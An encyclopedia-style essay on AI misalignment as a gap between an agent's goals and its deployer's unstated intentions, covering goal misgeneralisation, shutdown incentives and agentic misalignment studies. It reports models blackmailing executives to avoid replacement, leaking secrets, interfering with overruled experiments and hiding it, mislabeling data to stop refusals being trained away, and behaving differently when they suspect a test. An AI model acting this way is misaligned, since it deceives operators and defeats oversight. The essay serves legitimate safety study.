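# Misalignment as a conflict between an agent's goals and its deployer's unstated intentions

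## What it means for an agent's goals to conflict with unstated intentions

In AI safety research, misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people meant it to pursue. It has become a practical concern with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its task. Deployers tend to give an agent a short request and rely on it to work out the rest. When the agent then does something the deployer never wanted, people often call it misaligned, even if nobody wrote down the limit it crossed.

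Suppose a small company runs an agent on the server that holds its customer records. The disk is nearly full, so the administrator who deployed the agent types "free up disk space". The agent lists the largest folders and finds one of 600 gigabytes that nobody has opened for months. This folder holds the company's only backups. The agent deletes it and reports that the disk now has plenty of room.

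The instruction is what the deployer wrote. The agent carried it out, since the disk now has more free space. The intention is what she meant the agent to achieve and to avoid, whether or not she stated it. She wanted the server to keep running, and she took for granted that nothing irreplaceable would be lost. An unstated constraint is a limit that a deployer takes for granted and leaves out of the instruction. The agent's internal goal is whatever its behaviour works to bring about, regardless of what anyone told it to do. That goal could be the deployer's own aim, including its limits. It could also be to free as many gigabytes as possible, or to produce a closing message that satisfies whoever checks the work.

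The example is invented but plausible. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* (2026), reported that an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it, and later apologised for a "typo".

### Why every instruction leaves something out

The deployer could have written a longer instruction, but it is hard to see what length would have been enough. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Using this definition, let *I* be the set of end states that satisfy the instruction, and *D* the set that the deployer would accept as what she meant. *I* is enormous. It contains the state in which the agent has emptied a cache, but also states in which it has deleted the backups or the customer database, uninstalled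 the accounting software, or moved everything to a public file-sharing site. Adding "but keep the backups" removes only some of these states from *I*. To bring *I* wholly inside *D*, the deployer would have to foresee and rule out every unwelcome way of freeing space, including many that she has never had to rule out for a human colleague.

A state can also belong to *D* but not to *I*. For example, if the low-space warning came from a broken monitoring script, the deployer would be glad to see the script repaired and no space freed.

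An instruction can leave out details that the deployer has not yet decided. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions are parts of larger plans that are typically partial, with details that people fill in later as they need them. The deployer may have no view yet on whether last year's training videos should go, though she would have answered at once if anyone had asked her about the backups. The definition of misalignment works best for constraints like the one on the backups, which she already holds but has not voiced, and less well for questions she has not settled. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an extreme case in which there may be no answer to whether a robot's designers intended its reaction to an asteroid impact, because they never thought about asteroids.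 Carlsmith suggests asking there whether the behaviour "would be unwanted", which replaces a fact about what someone meant with a guess about what they would say.

These gaps are common in records of real work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions between software developers and coding agents, and distinguished instructions (what the developer explicitly asks for) from intentions (what the developer actually wants). They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. In 26.95% of the episodes the agent had misread the request, and in 44.10% of those misreadings the developer's prompt had left a consequential gap. One agent, asked for pagination, built a page that scrolls endlessly when the developer wanted numbered pages to click through. The percentages are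 approximate, because the method misses every case in which a developer silently repaired the damage and the labels are mostly a language model's judgements. Unstated intentions also don't account for all the failures, since the most common complaint, at 38.33%, was that the agent had broken a constraint the developer had stated outright.

According to *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a paper that proposes an evaluation of what users leave unsaid, most existing agent evaluations assume that success criteria are fully specified, but real tasks often depend on unstated constraints.

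### The definition and where it came from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives a standard current definition: a model is misaligned when it "acquires goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers". This section discusses misalignment in that sense, as a conflict between the goal a system pursues and the goal people intended for it.

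The same review's main text uses a looser wording, in which a misaligned system is one with a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its glossary adds values and norms to intentions. The disk case could count as misalignment under one wording and not the other. The deletion plainly conflicted with what the deployer intended, but that does not establish that the agent had a conflicting goal, and a single deletion is thin evidence even of a propensity. The choice of party also matters, because the company that developed the model, the company that operates the agent and the employee who types the request may all mean different things by the same task. They would presumably agree about the backups, which is one reason the example is simple.

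Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the same split between goal-based and behaviour-based definitions across the philosophical literature, along with some definitions that accept either. Thorstad also cautions that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned on a goal-based definition, so one cannot judge from the word alone how much harm to expect.

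Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described this problem before the current vocabulary existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture on machines that learn published in *Science*, recalls old stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener's industrial example is closer to the disk example. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Wiener warned that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and too irrevocable for them to interfere, they "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". An agent that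 deletes the only copy of something acts both too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere.

Just before that sentence, Wiener wrote that when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, one must expect unsatisfactory results. Later authors quote this point less often. His warning therefore covers both a wrong purpose in the machine and an incomplete message to it. He didn't need to separate the two, because a machine of his day had only the purpose its programmers gave it. A present-day agent has goals of its own, in the sense that training shapes them before any deployer gives it instructions.

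In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property intent alignment and said that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want it to do.

Christiano's definition depends on the word "trying", which is about "the motives of the assistant, not about their knowledge or ability". He compares the AI to a human assistant who does their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that the operator would mind it, and still be aligned. Christiano would call an assistant aligned if they went out to buy apples because they thought the operator liked them, even if the operator in fact preferred oranges. The assistant is pursuing "what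 the operator wants" under that description (philosophers say *de dicto*), although apples are not what the operator wants (*de re*). By the same reasoning, an agent that deleted the backups because it honestly believed the deployer wanted the folder gone would be an aligned agent that had made a terrible mistake.

Many people will find that verdict odd, and Christiano grants that a broader definition would be defensible. Christiano's argument for the narrow one is practical, since a broad definition would include many problems, such as finding out what people really prefer, that Christiano considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Christiano also calls the narrow definition extremely imprecise, because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system, and finds the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome.

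Carlsmith draws nearly the same line in terms of behaviour, defining misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. A system that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share price has behaved in an unintended way without being misaligned. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. Carlsmith admits that the line is sometimes hard to draw, and a puzzle credited to Christiano shows why. If the trading system's false beliefs stay as they are, its owner would do better if it were trying to *lose* money. Likewise, if an agent mistakes the backups for rubbish, its deployer would be better off if it hoarded rubbish. Saying that such an agent has the right objective therefore presupposes a common-sense picture of what its goals and abilities were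 supposed to produce together.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misalignment even more narrowly, as cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent.

### Intentions among the possible targets

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, lists six things an AI system might align with, and intentions are only one of them. The right-hand column below applies each to the disk.

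| Target, as Gabriel defines it | What it would ask of the agent on the server |
|---|---|
| Instructions: do what the person instructs | Free some space; the deletion complies |
| Expressed intentions: do what the person intends | Free space and keep whatever cannot be replaced |
| Revealed preferences: do what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Copy her past clean-ups, in which she emptied caches and left the backups alone |
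| Informed preferences: do what the person would want if rational and informed | Perhaps advise a second disk, if she would want one on learning how often disks fail |
| Interest or well-being: do what is objectively best for the person | Perhaps make a second copy of the backups, though she never asked for one |
| Values: do what morally ought to be done, as the individual or society defines it | Keep customers' records even if she wanted them gone to hide something from an auditor |

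The definition of misalignment as a conflict with intentions corresponds to the second row. Gabriel labels this row "expressed intentions", but his explanation also covers unstated ones. An agent that grasped the intention behind a request would follow its implied meaning, and in mundane tasks would know not to destroy property. He thinks the agent may need a complete model of human language and interaction to do this, including the culture and institutions that help people understand what a phrase implies. For example, anyone who knows what backups are for would understand that a request to "free up disk space" doesn't permit deleting the only backups.

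Judging an agent by the second row, intentions, has two drawbacks. Intentions are harder to establish than instructions, because no log contains them. They are also a weaker moral standard than values, because an agent can serve a deployer's intention perfectly while helping her do something wicked. Since intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, Gabriel ultimately favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. Intentions are still the relevant standard for the narrower question of whether an agent did what its deployer meant. An agent that refused to help its deployer deceive an auditor would depart from her intention, though it might deserve praise for refusing.

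### Four explanations of the same deletion

Even when it is clear what the deployer intended, an agent can depart from that intention for different reasons. In the first case, the agent deleted the backups with no way of knowing that they were the only copy. The deployer believed that a hosting company kept a second copy and had said so in a note on the server, but the company had lost its copy and told no one. Nothing on the server contradicted the note, and the deployer would have given the same false assurance if asked. The agent acted out of ignorance, and a careful human administrator would have made the same deletion.

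In an inference failure, the agent misses a requirement that was discoverable, meaning that the agent could have learned it from its surroundings or by asking. For example, a file in the folder might have stated that the folder held the only backups, or the deployer might have been at her desk and would have answered a message within a minute. The agent took the folder for rubbish because it had not been opened for months, which is normal for backups.

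The definition singles out goal conflict. In this case, the agent had worked out that the folder held the only backups and that the deployer would not want them deleted, but it deleted them anyway because its behaviour served some other end, such as freeing as many gigabytes as possible.

The agent may also have known about the limit, tried to respect it, and failed, which is an execution failure. For example, it may have meant to clear a cache, but the cache contained a link to the backup folder, and the delete command followed the link. SC Media UK reported a similar case in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026), which attributed the deletion to an agent's handling of junctions, Windows folders that point to other folders.

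Under Christiano's definition, only the goal conflict is misalignment. Tang and colleagues count any breakdown that a developer visibly objects to, so they would include all four once the deployer complained. The distinction matters because each explanation calls for a different repair. Ignorance calls for better records, while an inference failure calls for an agent that reads more carefully or asks more often. An execution failure may need only a change to the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, context and permissions) so that a delete command stops at links. None of these repairs would help much with an agent that understood the limit and ignored it.

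Researchers usually trace a conflicting goal to one of two sources. In goal misspecification, a developer or user gives a system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. For example, training might reward an agent for every gigabyte it frees. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training data but wrongly applies it in new situations. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to fetch a coin went to the coin's old location after researchers moved it. Similarly, an agent trained only on servers where large, untouched folders were safe to delete might learn to delete large, untouched folders.

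The explanations can also overlap. On Christiano's account, an aligned AI decides whether to ask a question by weighing how much the answer matters to the operator, how sure it already is, and how annoying the interruption would be. It can weigh these factors badly and still be aligned. But an agent whose goal is to free up gigabytes has no reason to weigh them, so it too would leave the file in the folder unread. Because this looks like carelessness from outside, the deployer would correctly identify what the agent missed but wrongly attribute it to an inference failure.

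The deletion itself does not show which of these accounts is correct, because in every version the server's log contains a delete command, the backups are gone, and the agent reports success. Harm is also a poor guide. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. For example, the agent that cares only about gigabytes would please everyone on a server with nothing but caches to delete. An agent's apology for a typo does not establish that it made one, either.

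Human judges struggle to identify the cause of a failure even when they have more information. When two researchers on Tang's team independently labelled the same 100 episodes, they agreed on the form of the failure in 79% of cases and on its cause in 65%. Their categories of cause differed from the four used here, but the difficulty is the same. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs to know what information the agent had, what it wrote while it worked, and whether it would have acted differently with different information.

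Researchers disagree about where the fault in such cases usually lies, and about whether the definition is adequate for how people use it. Some place the fault in the agent's goals and expect better wording to help little. Others place it in the instructions, which leave the agent to guess. Others focus on how the agent interprets instructions, and hold that it should treat an instruction as evidence of what the deployer wants and remain unsure of the rest. Some would replace private intentions with public rules as the standard. The most sceptical hold that neither goals nor intentions are definite enough for the definition to work, in part because, as Großmann argues, people can easily reconstruct an intention once they have seen the damage.

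## The view that the fault lies in the agent's goals

Many AI safety researchers think the most worrying departures from a deployer's intentions come from the agent's goals. On this view, the agent that deleted the backups may have understood its deployer well enough, but training had given it a different goal, so a more careful instruction would have done little to help.

### How training instils a goal nobody intended

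Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Even an exactly correct reward may not determine the agent's goal. On the training servers imagined earlier, large, untouched folders were always safe to delete, so an agent whose goal is to remove rubbish and an agent whose goal is to remove such folders earn the same reward, and training favours neither. If such a folder holds the backups on a later server, only the second agent would delete it.

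Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the first demonstrations of this failure, goal misgeneralisation. Their definition also requires the agent to keep its skills in the new situation, so that it competently pursues the wrong goal. The failure can occur when training is varied enough to teach robust skills and some proxy tracks the intended objective during training but diverges from it later. These conditions are common, but they do not determine which goal the agent learns. That depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm, which the researchers expect to favour proxies that are simpler or are rewarded more often.

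Their best-known demonstration is the coin-fetching agent mentioned earlier. It played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of these test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may have come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

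A further test showed that several goals can fit the same training history. The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. The actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The designers had rewarded reaching the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Nobody could have told these three goals apart by watching the agent play during training.

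Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why a few such levels matter. Suppose the reward is scaled so that the total from any level lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels on which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training may stop. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each level where the two differ and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can stop with this agent unchanged. If the goals call for different behaviour in a share β of situations after deployment, and pursuing the proxy there can lower the score by more than C, the agent can fall short of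 the best achievable score by more than βC. The theorem proves that such an agent is possible but does not show that training will produce it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective avoids the problem in the ideal case. During training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible agent. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary chooses levels with the coin somewhere else. Current versions of this method resist goal misgeneralisation better than standard training, though not always. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels. This assumption is hard to meet for unstated intentions, because a developer who never thought about backups may not have scored their deletion correctly either.

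The same pattern can arise without any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns. In each example, the computer asked for both values before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its prompt said to answer once all the values were known. It had learned to ask at least one question. In another experiment, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that took the wrong order, it kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it repeatedly received. Its competence made the outcome worse, since an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

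Developers train current models in several stages, and the later stages are partly meant to correct problems left by the earlier ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how goals change across such stages. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, and gave most of them a second stage of training with its own target. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including some it had never seen. The agents chose fairly consistently, since a single score per object correctly predicted which of two an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that were not part of the new target. These are toy mazes, but if language models behave similarly, a final round of training to respect people's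 limits may add a goal without removing the old one.

### Goals represented inside the model

A habit of moving right counts as a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a model's behaviour fit a goal, not that the model represent one internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) is about a stronger kind of goal. Under its definition, a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

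Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned components. One estimates the current state of its surroundings, another predicts what each action would lead to, and a third predicts the reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and acts on the sequence with the highest score. If the component that predicts reward has learned to recognise certain outcomes as desirable, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

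This structure shows why better planning can worsen the result. Suppose a disk-cleaning agent is built the same way. Better predictions will help it avoid accidents. But if it scores outcomes only by gigabytes freed, they will also help it find the backup folder, foresee that an ordinary delete command will fail on a protected folder, and plan a way past the protection.

Language models have no separate component labelled as a goal. Ngo and colleagues consider it an important open question whether a single network can do this kind of planning implicitly, but they cite networks that learned to predict the results of their actions or to plan routes without being designed to. Some researchers doubt that current models have goals in this sense.

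A capable model will presumably understand what its developers wanted, but Ngo and colleagues argue that it may not adopt that as its goal, because a model does not choose its goals. A training algorithm selects them for low error and for properties such as simplicity, and the goals that correlate most consistently with reward are the most likely to be selected. If human judges regularly reward answers that sound right, the goal of being convincing brings more reward than the goal of being correct, and a good understanding of the judges would help a model convince them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly.

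Ngo and colleagues expect models to learn some wanted goals along with unwanted ones, but they doubt that the wanted goals will constrain the others. For example, a system might learn both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, a wide enough search for profitable plans will turn up some that it considers honest but we don't.

### Why an agent might resist interruption

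An agent can also depart from its deployer's wishes in ways that have little to do with its particular goal. Suppose an agent must keep a disk clear for a month, and on the third day the administrator decides to switch it off. The disk may fill if the agent is off, so staying on serves the task. Keeping the administrator's password does too, although nobody asked the agent to do either. Philosophers call such aims instrumental because they are useful for something else. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Ngo and colleagues trace the general claim to Nick Bostrom, who argued that a few subgoals help with almost any final goal.

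Ngo and colleagues attribute a formal version of the argument to Turner and others, and a small calculation shows the idea behind it. An agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. If all four outcomes have random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that picks the best outcome must stay on three times in four. If staying on lets it reach 99 outcomes, it must stay on 99 times in 100. Turner's theorem covers agents that choose optimally and have randomly drawn goals, although later work extends it to some agents that choose less than optimally.

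Developers do not choose goals at random, and they can try to train an agent that accepts being switched off. An agent with a short task, such as fetching coffee, also needs to keep running only until it finishes. The argument that agents will resist shutdown to achieve their goals is therefore strongest for agents with long-running, open-ended goals. Behaviour that looks like self-protection can also have other causes. DeepMind researchers traced one apparent case of resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions.

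### The 2025 agentic misalignment study

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether language models would act against the companies that deployed them. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could read all of it and send messages without approval. The emails revealed that a new executive, Kyle, was having an affair, which gave Alex the means to blackmail him. In another scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and a competitor asked it for confidential blueprints. The researchers did not instruct any model to blackmail anyone or leak anything.

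The researchers varied two factors. The first was a conflict between Alex's goal and the company's direction. In the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions to a model, they told Alex to serve American interests above all, and the emails then showed the company turning towards a global outlook. The second was a threat of replacement, in which Alex read that the company would decommission it that day and install a new model. The researchers also ruled out gentler options. For example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and Alex could not reach the rest of the board.

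The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each model did the harmful thing. In the middle column, Alex had no assigned goal, and according to the emails, its replacement would have the same priorities.

| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking blueprints: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
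| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
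| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

Newer models have superseded all 16, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern across the columns still matters. In the runs with a conflicting goal, one could say that Alex was only obeying its system prompt. The company had written down one aim and then changed its mind, so the fault would lie at least partly in the instructions. That reading fits GPT-4.1, whose blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero once it had no assigned goal, but not Claude Opus 4, which still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of the runs without one. Models gave different reasons in those runs. Some distrusted the assurance about the replacement, some reasoned that losing them would hurt the company, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not say how much of the behaviour came from a drive to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

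When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in one of 100 runs of Llama 4 Maverick, so coming across a secret was not enough to make the models prone to blackmail. The particular goal mattered less than the conflict. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under all eight goals the researchers tried, though the rate ranged from 84% for a goal about individual autonomy to 2% for one that put ethical principles first. In a deliberately far-fetched variant, the agent could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Seven of the ten models tested did so in more than half of their runs.

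The strongest evidence for the view comes from a test of explicit prohibitions. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety, use personal affairs as leverage, or disclose confidential information outside the company. With both the goal and the threat in place, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and leaking from 96% to 75%. The model still often broke these limits after they were stated, although stating them prevented more than half of the blackmail.

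### Repairing the behaviour through training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later investigated the cause of the behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training for the Claude 4 models, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. When given tools in a dramatic office scenario, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in its initial training on text about how AIs behave in such stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

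The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three scenarios. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked about as well, even though in these the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with such methods, scored 0% on these tests.

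The success of these methods supports the view that such behaviour should be repaired in the model, and that examples of good conduct may not generalise far enough without the reasons for it. But the diagnosis differs from the coin story, in which training rewarded a rival goal that fitted the data. Here the model lacked guidance for an unfamiliar situation and took on a role from fiction, and it is debatable whether such a role is a goal. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

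Other researchers have rerun two of the 2025 scenarios on newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that every model tested clearly refused to leak documents. In the blackmail scenario, models either refused or ran out of space while refusing. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

### Harmful compliance and the 2026 follow-up

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios. They wrote new simulated workplaces, ran each one 20 times per model in their main comparisons, and used another AI model to classify the outcomes. They divide their findings into harmful compliance, in which a model follows a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions.

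Only agentic misalignment is a conflict between an agent's goals and the intentions of the person it works for. In one scenario, the founder of a failing company wanted help hiding a payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records for him in 20 of 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The agents that helped did what the founder intended, including what he deliberately left unsaid. Lynch and colleagues think such compliance generally happened because the models failed to notice the harm. In other runs of the same scenario, a model noticed the fraud and secretly warned the investors. The researchers count this as agentic misalignment and think the model should have openly refused to continue.

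In one scenario, set in an AI laboratory, the agent's colleagues had overruled its objection to an experiment on another AI model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 concealed interference once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. Open interference was more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped or changed the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team. In a different scenario, leaders had dismissed an agent's concern about a misleading safety claim. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential material outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, six models did so once each, and six never did.

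The cleanest experiment in the follow-up changed only the stated consequences of a task. Models read records in which another AI had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and labeled whether it had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use that label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 77 of 90 cases. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label in 15. For Claude Opus 4.8, the count fell from 67 to 3. Misreading the question cannot easily explain this change, because the question and the records stayed the same. The labels depended on what the models expected them to cause, which is close to what Ngo and colleagues mean by a goal.

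Clearer instructions helped here as well. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 77 to 6, mostly because it declined to give a label, which the researchers regard as legitimate. But under the original definition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 24 of 90 cases even when the researchers offered it an explicit option to decline.

The models in these cases acted to protect other AIs, to keep safety claims honest or to preserve refusals they thought right. These goals are not crude proxies like gigabytes, and the models' developers probably wanted some version of each concern. An agent can therefore work against its operator because its developer succeeded in giving it values but not restraint in acting on them.

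### Provocation, small samples and suspicion of a test

Critics can object that the researchers built these scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. For the 2025 study, they repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and left the models few options besides causing harm or failing. They also placed the affair and the shutdown side by side, and acknowledged that this may have encouraged models to use every detail they were given. Anthropic replies that it was looking for what could happen, not how often it does, and that the behaviour also appeared in models for which nobody had tuned the prompts. Lynch and colleagues say much the same about their own search, and warn that a low count may only mean they had not found the version of a scenario in which that model was most likely to misbehave.

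This answers the objection by showing that goals can cause departures from intention. It doesn't support the claim that they explain most of them, and the misreadings that Tang and colleagues found in ordinary coding sessions suggest that they don't. Anthropic knew of no real cases in 2025, but some have since become known. Lynch and colleagues point to an agent that later published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, and in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests.

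Twenty runs per model is also a small sample. By the formula that Lynch and colleagues use for their margins of error, 11 concealed interferences in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 is consistent with a rate as high as 16%. The researchers say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but cannot rank models. The count for Gemini 3.1 Pro is high enough to be meaningful despite the small sample, but a difference between one leak and none means very little.

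The hardest problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. In the 2025 study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. Anthropic inferred that artificial scenarios may understate the danger, but warned that a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour. The follow-up's results are less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, more than any other model, and concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs where the model voiced no suspicion, but concede that it could have been suspicious without saying so.

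Researchers have found that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for reading words from a model's internal activity. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading the blackmail scenario, before it had written anything. The model never blackmailed anyone in this scenario, but when the researchers switched off the patterns linked to suspicion, it did so in about 7% of runs, according to Lynch and colleagues. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that internal signs of "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during the model's training. Anthropic declined to publish full results on these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was in a test, according to a passage of its system card that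 Simon Willison quotes. A score of zero on the blackmail scenario may therefore reflect a better-behaved model, a more suspicious one, or both.

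## The view that the fault lies in incomplete instructions

In several of the experiments that seem to show agents pursuing goals of their own, clearer instructions reduced the misbehaviour. Some researchers therefore think the fault lies in the instructions. On their view, the agent on the server did what its deployer told it to do, but she hadn't told it that she valued the backups more than the space they took up.

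### What happens to the things an objective omits

Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) gives the formal argument for this view in an often-repeated remark. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may hate the result. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* gives a household example. A robot's owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, and the robot cooks the cat because its objective includes nutrition but not sentimental value.

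A small calculation shows why an agent neglects what its instructions omit. The agent has 10 units of effort to split between speed, *x*, and care, *y*, and its work is worth √*x* + √*y* to the deployer. Each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, so an even split is best, giving √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If the deployer mentions only speed, the agent sets *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, because any effort spent on care would take away from speed. The value then falls to √10 ≈ 3.16.

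The loss may not show at first. Suppose the agent starts with 2 units on speed, 2 on care and 6 idle, and the deployer asks for more speed.

| Stage | Speed | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 6 units idle | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| All idle units now on speed | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| One unit moved from care to speed | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| No care left | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

While the agent can go faster by putting in more effort, the instruction works well and the deployer has no reason to doubt it. It starts to hurt her only when the agent has to be less careful to go any faster.

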